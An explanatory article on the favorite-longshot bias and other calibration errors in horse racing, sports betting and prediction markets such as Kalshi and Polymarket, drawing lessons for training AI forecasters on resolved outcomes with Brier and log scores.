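# What betting market biases teach about training AI forecasters on resolved outcomes

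## Prices, probabilities and forecasts scored against outcomes

A betting market lets people stake money on the outcome of an uncertain event. The odds or prices imply probabilities, which are generally informative. In horse racing, for example, the horses that attract the most money win the most races. But the probabilities are also wrong in systematic ways, which psychologists and economists have documented since the late 1940s. The best-known error is the favorite-longshot bias, in which bets on unlikely outcomes cost more than their true chances warrant and bets on likely outcomes cost less.

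AI forecasters are a much newer source of probabilities. Most are language models, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that answer questions such as whether a government will fall before the end of the year. Some developers now train these models on resolved outcomes, the recorded yes or no answers to questions that have been settled. A model trained this way has no money at stake, but it can still misstate probabilities, and the long study of betting prices is a useful guide to how that happens.

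### How odds and prices imply a probability

A bookmaker offering odds of 9/1 pays a winning bettor $9 for every $1 staked and returns the stake. The bettor breaks even by winning one time in ten, so the odds imply a probability of 10%. In general, odds of a/b imply a probability of b/(a + b). Many countries use decimal odds, which give the total paid back per $1 staked, and the implied probability is one divided by the odds. Prediction market prices need no conversion. A typical contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 10 cents implies a probability of 10%. The buyer risks 10 cents to make 90, the same as betting at 9/1.

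This arithmetic gives a break-even point. Whether that point is a good estimate of the event's probability depends on how the market sets its prices.

Many racetracks use pooled, or parimutuel, betting, in which the bettors set the odds. All stakes go into one pool, the operator keeps a share (the track take), and the holders of winning tickets divide the rest. *Pari-Mutuel Betting Markets and the Favourite-Longshot Bias* (Whelan, 2026) uses the example of a $1,000 pool with a 10% take, which leaves $900 to pay out. If bettors put $450 on the winner, each winning dollar gets $2 back; if they put $600 on it, each gets $1.50. If the $450 horse has two rivals, with $300 and $250 bet on them, those two would pay $3.00 and $3.60. Each horse's implied probability is one divided by its payout per dollar, which gives 50%, 33.3% and 27.8%. These add up to 111% because of the take. Dividing each by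 the total gives 45%, 30% and 25%, the same as each horse's share of the money bet.

The probability implied by a betting pool is a horse's share of the money staked. It equals the horse's true chance of winning only if bettors happen to spread their stakes in proportion to the horses' chances, which Whelan remarks would be something of a coincidence. Bettors also do not know their final odds when they bet. The operator displays provisional odds, sometimes refreshed every 30 or 45 seconds, but a surge of late bets can still change them.

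Bookmakers, by contrast, quote fixed odds. A bettor who takes 9/1 keeps 9/1 even if the odds later change, and a bookmaker who misjudges the race can lose money. The odds combine the bookmaker's estimate, adjustments as bets come in, and a profit margin. For a match between two equal teams, a bookmaker might offer 10/11 on each. Those odds imply a probability of 52.4% for each team, or 104.8% in total, and dividing each probability by the total scales it back to 50%. This scaling assumes that the bookmaker spreads the margin in proportion to the probabilities. If outsiders carry more than a proportional share, their scaled probabilities are still too high.

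On an exchange, traders bet against each other. The largest exchanges are Kalshi, which is American and federally regulated, and Polymarket, whose customers trade in cryptocurrency. One trader, the maker, posts an offer, say to buy "yes" at 10 cents. Another, the taker, accepts it and in effect buys "no" at 90 cents, and the two stakes make up the dollar that the winner collects. The exchange takes no side and earns money from fees. The displayed price may be the latest trade or the midpoint between the best offers to buy and to sell, so if a thinly traded contract has a buyer at 3 cents and a seller at 7, "5%" is only a rough estimate of the probability.

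### Calibration and the calibration slope

A forecaster is calibrated when events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, events given a 20% chance should happen 20% of the time. A single event cannot show whether a forecaster is calibrated. Testing calibration requires grouping many resolved questions by stated probability and comparing that probability with how often the events in each group happened.

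Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. If 30% of the questions in a set resolve yes (the set's base rate), somebody who answers 30% to every question is perfectly calibrated, but the answers don't help tell which questions will resolve yes. In their survey of the field, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) therefore say forecasts should be as sharp as calibration allows. A sharp forecast commits to a narrow range of outcomes, which for a yes-or-no question means a probability near 0% or 100%.

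The favorite-longshot bias is a calibration error in which prices overstate the chances of longshots and understate those of favorites. If contracts that cost 5 cents win 3% of the time, their buyers lose 40% of their money on average, while traders who pay 95 cents for "no" win 97% of the time and earn about 2%. The same two-point error matters much less in the middle of the range, where buyers of 50-cent contracts that win 48% of the time lose only 4% on average. Whelan credits the psychologist Richard Griffith with an early demonstration, in 1949, that bettors at American racetracks lost more on longshots than on favorites.

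Percentage points are therefore a poor measure of this kind of error, and statisticians prefer log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), also called the logit. A probability of 50% has log-odds of zero, 70% has 0.85, 90% has 2.20 and 99% has 4.60. The values for 30%, 10% and 1% are the same with a minus sign. The scale stretches out the extremes, so moving from 3% to 5% is a step of 0.53, compared with 0.08 for moving from 50% to 52%.

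On this scale a straight line can describe a whole pattern of miscalibration:

logit P(y = 1) = a + b · logit(p)

Here p is the price or forecast, and y is the outcome, 1 for yes and 0 for no. Fitting the line to a batch of resolved questions with logistic regression gives a and b, where b is the calibration slope. When a is 0 and b is 1, the stated probabilities match the true ones.

Suppose the slope is 1.32 and a is zero. A price of 70 cents has log-odds of 0.847. Multiplying by 1.32 gives 1.118, or odds of 3.06 to 1 in favor. The true chance is therefore 3.06/4.06, or about 75%. The table applies the same steps to other prices and to a slope below 1.

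| Stated probability | True chance if the slope is 1.32 | True chance if the slope is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.0% | 8.7% |
| 10% | 5.2% | 14.7% |
| 30% | 24.6% | 33.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 75.4% | 66.3% |
| 90% | 94.8% | 85.3% |
| 95% | 98.0% | 91.3% |

A slope above 1 means the stated probabilities are compressed too far toward 50%, as prices are under the favorite-longshot bias. The contract that costs 5 cents and wins 3% of the time fits a slope of about 1.18. A slope below 1 means the forecasts are overconfident, too close to 0% or 100%. Correcting for one of these faults makes the other worse.

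The intercept a measures errors that run in one direction. With a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.3, events priced at 50% would happen only 43% of the time, and "yes" would be too expensive at every price. In races with many runners, a compressed market will have a positive intercept along with its slope above 1. If the intercept were zero, every horse priced below 50% would be overpriced. In a race where no horse is above 50%, that is impossible, because the normalized prices and the true chances both add up to 100%. The point where overpricing turns into underpricing must therefore be below 50%. The slope and intercept are only a crude summary of the curve, since a market could have a slope of 1 overall and still be badly miscalibrated below 5 cents, where there may be too few contracts to influence the fit.

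### The Brier score and the log score

Calibration describes a batch of forecasts, so grading a single forecast, and training a model on the grades, requires a scoring rule. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome y, (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

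The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is zero for a perfect forecast and negative otherwise, so higher is better. A forecast of 90% scores −0.11 if the event happens and −2.30 if it does not. The two rules differ most on confident mistakes. If the forecast is 99% instead of 90% and the event does not happen, the Brier score worsens from 0.81 to 0.98, and can never exceed 1. The log score falls from −2.30 to −4.61, and it keeps falling without limit as the forecast approaches 100%. Both are proper scoring rules, meaning the expected score is best when the forecaster reports the probability it believes.

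If the true chance of the 5-cent contract paying out is 3%, a forecaster who says 3% has an expected Brier score of 0.0291, and one who says 5% has an expected score of 0.0295. The error that costs a bettor an average of 40% of the stake worsens the forecaster's expected score by only 0.0004. A forecaster can therefore have a good average score despite giving bad probabilities for rare events, and training a model on that score provides very little signal to correct them.

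### How outcomes train a forecaster, and how good AI forecasters are

Training uses questions whose answers are already known. The model receives a question, the exact rule and date for settling it, and information from before a cutoff date, when the outcome was still open. It reasons in writing and states a probability. A program compares that probability with the outcome and computes a reward, such as the Brier score with its sign reversed. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make answers that earn high rewards more likely. Over thousands of questions, this changes how the model weighs evidence and how confident its forecasts are. In practice, the hard part is enforcing the cutoff. Xu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of leakage: the supplied material may contain information from after the cutoff, or the text on which the developers first trained the model may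 already include the outcome. Both reward the model for knowing the answer, so its forecasting may not improve at all.

*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the typical AI forecasting system as a leading commercial model inside a "scaffold", a program that uses prompts and tools to guide the model through a long research process. In the post's example, a system from the company FutureSearch was asked whether the rate of colds and other respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It sent out subagents, cited 212 sources and gave a probability of 7% after five minutes, at a cost of $8. A rival system from the company Preseen gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster, one of a small group with outstanding records in forecasting contests, gave 5 to 10%, depending on how the question was read. The three forecasts are close, but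 nobody can score them before 2040.

On questions that resolve soon, the best systems have roughly caught up with the best people, and most of that progress is recent. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, using a score where zero means the teams are equal and a negative number means the bots did worse. The bot team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The last gap is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). Only the strongest bots came this close. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, and individual people still held the top four places on the summer leaderboard.

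The Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and machines, offers similar evidence. In spring 2026 humans took the first two places and Preseen's system came third. Forecasters on Metaculus then gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer cup, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In September an AI won for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). Events with a 15% chance happen about one time in seven, so this result alone doesn't prove the 15% was wrong. A cup also has only about fifty questions, so luck strongly affects who wins.

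A third comparison comes from ForecastBench, a standing test run by the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the institute reports that AI models have probably caught up, with the caveat that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has had to extrapolate from them. By November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, with general-purpose models about six months behind the specialized systems.

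Good Judgment disagrees, though it sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer. *Not So Fast* reports that language models have not matched the company's forecasters in client work, based on a small sample. Its more interesting objection is that an AI anchored to market prices will move whenever the market moves, even when the market is overreacting to news. Such an AI could score well and still repeat the market's mistakes.

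AI systems have begun to trade against the markets. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports one founder's claim that his system turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Unless that was luck, the system found prices that were wrong, which it could not have done just by copying them. Its own probabilities could still be wrong. A market price balances the bets of people with money at stake, and it reflects their tastes and misjudgments as well as the market's rules and fees. A trained forecast depends on the score used in training, the questions chosen, and the human writing the model first learned from. Which errors in market prices should we expect to find in trained forecasts?

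## Evidence from racetracks and bookmakers

Horse racing has the longest record of errors in betting prices. *Odds Adjustments by American Horse-Race Bettors* (Griffith, 1949) examined 1,386 races from 1947. Griffith grouped the horses by their odds and adjusted the payouts for the track take, which averaged 13%, and for the tracks' rounding down of payouts. In each group, he then multiplied the number of winners by the adjusted payout per dollar. If the odds matched the horses' chances, the product would equal the number of horses in the group. For example, 100 horses that each pay $5 per dollar should include 20 winners.

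The two numbers were close at all odds, so the crowd was good at judging horses. But favorites won somewhat more often than their odds implied, and longshots less often. The crossover came at a probability of about 16%, in races that averaged nine horses. Griffith then repeated the analysis on races from August 1934, when bettors had much less money and might have judged odds differently. The results were nearly identical, with the crossover at 18%.

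### The return curve

Snowberg and Wolfers (2010), in *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias*, used a far larger sample, all 6.4 million horse starts in the United States from 1992 to 2001. They used it mainly to test explanations of the bias against the prices of compound bets, such as naming the first two horses in order, but it also gives the most precise estimate of the bias itself. Bets on horses at 100/1 or longer lost 61% of the money staked, compared with 23% for bets on horses picked at random and 5.5% for bets on the favorite in every race.

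A horse at exactly 100/1 must win one race in 101 for its backers to break even. If they lose 61% of their stakes on average, it wins about one in 259. The curve is much flatter in the middle, with losses of about 18% from 4/1 to 9/1. People who pick horses at random lose a larger share of their stakes than the betting public as a whole, which loses only the take, because they bet as much on a long shot as on the favorite.

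Snowberg and Wolfers compared this curve with data from 2.7 million starts in Australia and 380,000 in Britain. The bias was equally clear in all three countries, even though American bettors set the odds through a pool, British bookmakers set their own, and Australian bookmakers competed with a state-run pool. Five older studies, starting with Griffith's, showed much the same pattern. *Empirical Evidence on the Preferences of Racetrack Bettors* (Jullien and Salanié, 2005) describes data from 34,443 British races between 1986 and 1995, in which bettors lost 25 pence per pound at 10/1 and less than 10 pence at even odds.

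Some earlier findings did not hold in the larger sample. Economists had suggested that bets on extreme favorites made a profit, but Snowberg and Wolfers found no profit from any simple strategy in any of their datasets. Small studies had also found that bettors overbet moderate longshots in the last race of the day, supposedly to win back their losses. In the full American data, betting on the last race did not differ significantly from betting on the others.

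Bookmakers' odds on soccer and tennis have the same bias. Hegarty and Whelan (2024), in *Comparing Two Methods for Testing the Efficiency of Sports Betting Markets*, sorted the possible bets on 84,230 European soccer matches and 55,988 professional tennis matches by their odds. Average payouts fell as the odds lengthened, most steeply among the longest odds. Even the 1% of bets with the shortest odds returned, on average, only 99.7% of the stake in soccer and 98.5% in tennis.

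Hegarty and Whelan also found a flaw in a common test for the bias. Some researchers regress outcomes on raw implied probabilities, without scaling them to add up to 100%. The bookmaker's margin inflates these probabilities, and it adds more percentage points to a favorite than to a longshot, so the fitted slope is too low. On the soccer data, this test showed no significant bias. With scaled probabilities, the win rate rose by 1.075 points for every point of probability, a clear sign of compressed prices. Some earlier reports of unbiased odds may therefore be due to this flaw in the test.

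### Hong Kong, baseball and differences between tracks

The best-known exception is Hong Kong. Busche and Hall (1988), in *An Exception to the Risk Preference Anomaly*, applied the usual methods to 2,653 races there and found that bettors seemed to be either risk neutral or risk averse. Risk-neutral bettors care only about average returns, so their betting makes the returns on favorites and longshots equal. Risk-averse bettors accept lower returns on safer bets, so favorites return slightly less than longshots, the opposite of the American pattern.

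According to Snowberg and Wolfers, a 1994 follow-up confirmed that the usual bias was absent in another 2,690 Hong Kong races and in 1,738 Japanese races. Yip's student dissertation, *Is there any faviourite longshot bias in the Hong Kong racetrack betting* (2007), also found no bias in Hong Kong data from 2006 and 2007. Busche and Hall's sample was probably large enough to reveal the bias, since Griffith detected it with about half as many races. To explain its absence, Busche and Hall point to the much larger sums bet on each race in Hong Kong than in North America. In a large pool, a skilled bettor can stake more before the bet itself worsens the odds much, so careful research pays better.

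Baseball is a more doubtful exception. *Market Efficiency and the Favorite-Longshot Bias* (Woodland and Woodland, 1994) found a reverse bias, with favorites too expensive and underdogs too cheap, but the error was too small to profit from after commissions. *The Reverse Favourite-longshot Bias and Market Efficiency in Major League Baseball* (Woodland and Woodland, 2003) added the seasons from 1990 to 1999, found a bias of almost exactly the same strength, and concluded that it appeared to be permanent.

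Critics questioned whether the reverse bias was statistically significant, and *Prospect Theory and the Favorite Long-Shot Bias in Baseball* (2023) supports their doubts. It covers 30,510 games from 2010 to 2022 and measures each team's strength by its average winning or losing margin over recent games. When a strong team met a weak one, the odds understated the strong team's chances, as in the ordinary favorite-longshot bias. Other games showed no significant bias. But the paper groups games by the teams' form instead of their odds, so the result could also mean that bettors pay too little attention to long-run records. Whelan's *Efficiencies and Favourite-Longshot Bias* (2026) reports no favorite-longshot bias in American bookmakers' baseball odds. Since the results conflict, any bias in baseball is probably small.

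American racetracks also differ from one another. Green, Lee and Rothschild (2019) collected 238,297 starts at 30 tracks between 2016 and 2018 for *Parallax and Tax*. The average take was 17%. The first two columns of the table give their results for all tracks combined. The other two, calculated from these, compare the probability implied by the odds, after removing the take, with how often such horses must have won.

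| Odds | Average loss per $1 | Implied probability | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1 | 15 cents | 41.5% | 42.5% |
| 20/1 | 29 cents | 4.0% | 3.4% |
| 50/1 | 47 cents | 1.6% | 1.0% |

On the log-odds scale, a line through the first and last rows has a slope of about 1.13, but individual tracks were often far from this average. At some, bets on favorites and longshots lost about the same, while at others bets on longshots did much worse. A bettor who picked horses at random would lose only the take at the unbiased tracks, and as much as twice the take at the most biased ones. The variation is too large to be chance (p < 0.001), and it remains after adjusting for the share of longshots at each track. Green and colleagues link it to the forecasts that tracks publish before betting opens. A correction fitted to all 30 tracks together would make the probabilities less accurate at tracks that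 had no bias.

### Which sports lean which way

Newall and Cortis (2021), in *Are Sports Bettors Biased toward Longshots, Favorites, or Both?*, reviewed the evidence across sports and proposed that the average bettor overrates both longshots and strong favorites. Which error appears would then depend on the probabilities on offer. In a race with many runners, hardly any horse has a better than even chance, so no bet looks safe and bettors go for the large payouts. When a strong soccer team plays a weak one, bettors back the strong team because it looks like a safe way to win money.

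The table lists the studies in their review alongside Whelan's more recent data. "Longshots" means bettors lose more on longshots, and "favorites" means they lose more on favorites.

| Sport and type of bet | Studies reviewed by Newall and Cortis | Whelan's data |
|---|---|---|
| Horse racing | Longshots in most countries | Longshots |
| Golf | Not covered | Longshots |
| Soccer | Mixed | Longshots |
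| Tennis | Longshots | Longshots |
| Baseball | Favorites | Neither |
| Ice hockey | Favorites | Longshots |
| Basketball (NBA), winner of the game | Not covered | Neither |
| American football, winner of the game | Not covered | Longshots |
| American football, point spread | Favorites | Not covered |

A point spread gives the weaker team a head start, so both sides of the bet should have about an even chance. Bettors still tend to prefer the stronger team. This is a different error from the favorite-longshot bias, because a spread bet has no longshot.

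The best support for the two-bias account comes from the only earlier study Newall and Cortis know of that pooled several sports. It combined horse racing with baseball, and found that expected losses shrank as the probability of winning rose, then grew again once that probability was somewhere above 40%. Tennis fits the account badly, because a match has only two possible winners and bettors still lose more on longshots. Hegarty and Whelan's soccer and tennis data are a bigger problem for the account. If bettors overrated strong favorites, the shortest odds should give some of the worst returns, but in both sports they gave the best. The account fits the older studies of team sports better than the large recent datasets, in which most sports show a bias toward longshots and a few show no clear bias.

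### Why the bias lasts

If favorites are too cheap, bettors who know this could back them until the odds are right. At a racetrack, the take usually makes such bets lose money. Suppose a horse has attracted 50% of the pool but has a 55% chance of winning. With a take of 17%, each winning dollar pays $1.66, so a dollar bet on the horse returns 91 cents on average. The horse's chance of winning would have to exceed 60% for the bet to be profitable on average.

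Overpriced longshots are even harder to correct, because the only way to bet against a horse in a pool is to back all its rivals. Suppose a horse has 2% of the money in the pool but only a 1% chance of winning. A bettor who backs the rivals, in proportion to what others have bet on them, gets back an average of 84 cents per dollar. Nobody can profit from the crowd's mistake, even though it has overrated the horse by a factor of two.

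Green and colleagues report that tracks take 15 to 21% of the simplest bets, which are on a horse to finish first, in the top two or in the top three. People who bet in bulk pay less, because tracks attract them with rebates. A rebate of 12 cents per dollar staked would turn the 9-cent loss on the horse with a 55% chance into a 3-cent profit. These bettors seem to correct part of the bias. In a separate sample of 6,500 races, the favorites' odds shortened and the longshots' odds lengthened during the last half hour of betting, and Green and colleagues attribute the late money to professionals. In their model, professionals keep backing favorites until their expected profit, after the fees they still pay, reaches zero. The odds are still biased at that point, but professionals would lose money by betting more to correct them.

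Bookmakers' customers face similar obstacles. Hegarty and Whelan used their fitted line to look for profitable bets and found 343 among 252,690 possible bets on soccer. Only 14 had a predicted profit statistically distinguishable from zero, and none did in tennis. Shopping around for the best odds might improve returns, but bookmakers often limit stakes at those odds and may cut off customers who take them regularly. Newall and Cortis add that small betting pools may offer too little money to justify the effort of correcting their odds.

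The take, the share of the betting pool that the track keeps, helps a bias persist but doesn't explain what causes it, because it cuts the payouts on all horses by the same proportion. Hong Kong's tracks also keep a share of the pool, and the usual bias is absent there.

Financial penalties therefore reduce errors only down to the cost of trading on them. People who bet on 50/1 horses lose about half their money, and many keep doing it. Better-informed bettors can push the price toward the true probability, but they have no reason to continue once the remaining error is worth less than the fee. If trading costs keep these errors from being corrected, markets with lower costs should have smaller errors.

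## Evidence from prediction markets since 2021

Prediction markets are a good test of this idea because trading on them costs much less than betting at a racetrack. Until April 2025, Kalshi charged only takers, the traders who accept posted offers. The fee was 7% of P × (1 − P), where P is the price in dollars, or 1.75 cents on a 50-cent contract and about a third of a cent on a contract at 5 or 95 cents. American racetracks take an average of 17% of the stakes. Betting against a longshot is also easy on a prediction market, since anyone can buy "no". If a 5-cent contract has a 3% chance of paying out, a taker who buys "no" at 95 cents makes about 1.7 cents on average after the fee, while the same kind of bet at a racetrack loses money.

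### Returns on Kalshi

Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, examined 46,282 Kalshi contracts on 12,403 events, from the exchange's launch in 2021 to April 2025. An event might be the Oscar for best actress, with a separate contract for each nominee. They left out contracts with less than $1,000 of trading and markets open for less than a day. For each contract they took the last price before closing and any prices at 24-hour intervals going back ten days. Every trade has a "yes" buyer and a "no" buyer, so they counted two prices for each, which gave them 313,972 in total. About two-thirds of these were at most 10 cents or at least 90 cents.

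The prices were informative, since contracts with higher prices won more often and the errors shrank as closing approached. But people who bought contracts for 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average. American bettors lost about as much on horses at 100/1 or longer, which is equivalent to a contract costing a cent or less. Contracts above 50 cents earned small profits, which were statistically significant above 70 cents even after fees. Takers did worse than makers, but both lost money on cheap contracts.

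The average contract lost 20% before fees. This average gives each contract the same weight whatever its price, so it can be negative even though every dollar one trader loses goes to another. For example, if a 5-cent contract wins 3% of the time, the "yes" buyer loses 40% on average and the "no" buyer, who pays 95 cents, gains 2%. Those two returns average to a 19% loss, although the traders together lose nothing.

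For a formal test, Bürgi and colleagues regressed each "yes" contract's profit on its price. If prices matched the true chances, the expected profit would be zero at every price. The estimate was instead −1.736 cents plus 0.034 cents for each cent of the price. A 5-cent contract therefore lost about 1.6 cents on average, and a 95-cent contract gained about 1.5 cents.

On Kalshi, the win rate rose by 1.034 points for every point of price, compared with the 1.075 that Hegarty and Whelan found in soccer odds. The lower figure doesn't show that Kalshi is less biased than bookmakers, because most of its prices are close to 0 or 100 cents, which limits how steep a fitted line can be. Even if every 5-cent contract lost and every 95-cent contract won, the slope would be only 1.11.

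The bias on Kalshi was present at every trading volume, although Busche and Hall thought that large pools might explain why Hong Kong's odds were unbiased. In closing prices, the coefficient on price was 0.045 for the fifth of contracts with the least trading and 0.032 for the fifth with the most, and it did not fall steadily in between.

Some evidence suggests that the bias is fading. The coefficient fell from 0.048 in 2024 to 0.021 in the first four months of 2025, but it had been almost as low in 2022, at 0.023. The fitted lines also imply that the improvement among cheap contracts was limited to "no" contracts. The average loss on a 5-cent "no" fell from 2.8 cents in 2024 to 0.1 in 2025, while the average loss on a 5-cent "yes" went from about 1.6 cents to 1.7.

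This difference between "yes" and "no" is a separate error from the favorite-longshot bias. In *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, Bartlett and O'Hara (2026) analyzed 41.6 million Kalshi trades and found that traders bet too much on "yes" in markets that mostly resolve "no". Bürgi and colleagues' fitted line for entertainment contracts shows "yes" buyers losing money at every price. On the log-odds scale, an error like this appears mainly in the intercept, so someone checking only the calibration slope could miss it.

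### Iowa and Intrade

Older prediction markets seem to have had less bias. The best known is the Iowa Electronic Markets, which the University of Iowa started as a research project with a market on the 1988 presidential election. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan report that a 2019 study by Berg and Rietz found no favorite-longshot bias in its prices. In an earlier version of their paper, Bürgi and colleagues (2025) explain that Iowa charged no fees, limited stakes to $500 and matched compatible offers centrally.

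The Iowa market had no fees and no bias, which fits the idea that trading costs allow pricing errors to persist. But its stake limit should also have allowed errors to persist, because it capped what an informed trader could earn by correcting a price. Iowa and Kalshi also differ in their subjects, traders and way of matching offers, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of fees.

Page and Clemen (2013) found that longshots on Intrade, a later exchange, were too expensive and favorites too cheap, but only in trades made well over ten days before closing. They suggested that traders were discounting a payout they would have to wait for. They found no significant errors closer to closing.

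Kalshi's prices do not follow this pattern. The coefficient was 0.036 at closing and 0.038 ten days earlier, with no clear trend in between. The cost of tying up money for months can hardly explain why contracts are mispriced on the day they close.

### Differences by subject and horizon

Ten days is a short window, and a single coefficient for all of Kalshi could hide large differences between subjects. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) addressed both problems with 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket, ending in December 2025. Le sorted the Kalshi trades into 216 groups by subject (six categories), time left until the contract closed (nine) and trade size (four), then estimated a calibration slope for each group. A slope above 1 means prices were too close to 50 cents, and a slope below 1 means they were too extreme. Le excluded prices below 5 cents and above 95, so the slopes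 do not cover the cheapest contracts.

The average slope was 0.99 in the last hour before closing and 1.32 more than a month before closing. The table gives Le's slopes for each subject on Kalshi at five of the nine horizons.

| Subject | Last hour | 12–24 hours | 2 days to 1 week | 1 week to 1 month | Over 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
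| Crypto | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.89 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

With a slope of 1.83 and an intercept of zero, a political contract at 70 cents has about an 83% chance of paying out, so its price is much too low. With a slope of 0.69, a weather contract at the same price has a 64% chance, so its price is too high.

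The individual slopes are less precise than you would expect from the number of trades, because thousands of trades may depend on a single election result and so are not independent tests. Le estimates that this dependence makes the standard errors about 50 times larger than a simple calculation would give, and that roughly half of the variation among the 216 slopes is noise. Even so, politics remains clearly above the average, and weather and entertainment clearly below it.

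The slope also rises with horizon partly because the mix of contracts changes. An hourly cryptocurrency contract does not exist a month before it closes. Le therefore repeated the analysis on 2,859 contracts that had trades at every stage, from the last day to more than a month out. From the last day to the longest horizon, the slope rose from 1.34 to 1.63 in politics and from 0.89 to 1.37 in sports. The results for crypto and weather were erratic because few such contracts last that long.

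Political prices are also compressed on Polymarket, with an average slope of 1.45, compared with 1.06 for both sports and crypto. But political compression on Kalshi is greater further from closing, and this pattern may not hold on Polymarket. More than a month before closing, the political slope is only 1.08 on Polymarket, compared with 1.73 on Kalshi.

### Why studies disagree about politics

Le's results for politics seem to contradict those of Bürgi and colleagues, whose coefficient for political contracts was only 0.022, below the 0.034 for Kalshi as a whole and not statistically significant. Bürgi and colleagues used a different price range and shorter horizons, but much of the disagreement probably comes from how each study weights its data. Bürgi and colleagues count each contract at most once a day, regardless of the amount traded. Le's slopes give large trades more weight, and in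 Kalshi's political markets large trades took place at less well-calibrated prices. The slope was 1.19 for political trades with a potential payout of $1 and 1.74 for those above $100. When Le counted every trade equally, the political slopes fell by an average of 0.33. On Polymarket, the link between trade size and compression was too uncertain to rely on.

One to three hours before closing, the political slope on Kalshi drops to 0.93, but this average combines groups of contracts with very different slopes and describes none of them well. It therefore doesn't show that the bias has vanished. Contracts on the Electoral College still had a slope of 1.81 at that horizon. Most of the trades were on the Trump administration, with a slope of 1.08, and a few were on the Biden administration, with a slope slightly below zero.

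### Overpriced favorites in weather markets

Weather markets are the clearest case of prices that are too extreme. Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite–Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, studied 2,189 events on daily maximum temperatures in ten cities from December 2025 to July 2026. Each event divides the possible temperatures into ranges, usually 7 to 11 of them, and exactly one range wins.

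About two days before the day's temperature peak, cheap contracts were overpriced by roughly 0.9 percentage points, a mild version of the usual bias. By six hours before the peak, that bias had disappeared and contracts between 75 and 95 cents were overpriced by about 10 points, so a temperature range priced at 85 cents would win only about 75% of the time. Le had too little Polymarket weather data to check whether Kalshi's short-horizon pattern held there, so this result is useful support from a second exchange.

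In July, a rule of buying "no" against these favorites returned 51% after fees. Only about a fifth of the "no" contracts won, but they were cheap enough for the rule to make a profit. The estimate is based on only 184 trades, has a 95% interval of 2% to 103%, and doesn't account for the gap between offers to buy and sell.

### How the counting changes the result on Polymarket

In the largest of these datasets, even the direction of the bias can depend on how researchers average their results. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, used 588 million Polymarket trades by 2.48 million accounts, from November 2022 to March 2026. They calculated what buyers would have earned before fees by holding each contract until it resolved, and defined longshots as purchases below 10 cents.

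Longshot buyers lost 19.3% of their stakes when every dollar counted equally. They paid an average of 1.17 cents for each dollar of potential payout and got back 0.94 cents, so a pricing error of less than a quarter of a percentage point caused this loss. The loss was 6.3% when every contract counted equally. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe combined the contracts for each event and counted every event equally, longshot buyers gained 4.1%.

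An invented example shows how the same purchases can produce both losses and gains. Suppose a market lists ten unrelated questions, each with one contract at 8 cents. Bettors spend $8 on each, and one of the ten pays out $100. The market also lists a party's nomination race, with a contract for each of 20 outsiders. Bettors spend $40 on each contract, and all 20 outsiders lose.

- By dollars, bettors spent $880 and got back $100, a loss of 89%.
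- By contract, one of the 30 contracts returned +1,150% and the other 29 returned −100%, which averages to a loss of 58%.
- By event, the nomination race counts once, as a single return of −100%. Together with the ten unrelated questions, the average over 11 events is a gain of 14%.

The nomination race has 91% of the weight in the calculation by dollars, 67% in the calculation by contract and 9% in the calculation by event. On Polymarket, the order of the three results is the same:

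| Weighting | Example | Longshots on Polymarket | 95% interval | Favorites on Polymarket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By dollars | −89% | −19.3% | −47.0% to +8.3% | +0.8% |
| By contract | −58% | −6.3% | −8.4% to −4.2% | +0.3% |
| By event | +14% | +4.1% | +1.3% to +6.9% | +0.4% |

Longshot returns tended to be worse in events with many contracts and in events that attracted the most longshot money. But the pattern is less simple than in the example. About 80% of the events had only one contract, and longshots in these lost 2.3% on average. The average gain by event came mostly from events with two to five contracts, where longshots gained 47% on average. The gain therefore doesn't show that longshots are a good bet in the typical Polymarket event.

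The interval for the result by dollars includes zero, so the 19.3% loss could be due to chance. The interval for the result by contract is much narrower, but that result depends on which contracts are included. Some contracts had not resolved when the data ended, and those that resolve quickly may differ from the rest. Among contracts due to close at least 90 days before the end of the data, the 6.3% loss becomes a 31% gain, while the loss by dollars grows to 24%. The results also depend on the price cutoff that defines a longshot. The loss by contract almost disappears with a cutoff of 5 cents and reaches 15% with a cutoff of 20 cents, which also turns the result by event into a loss.

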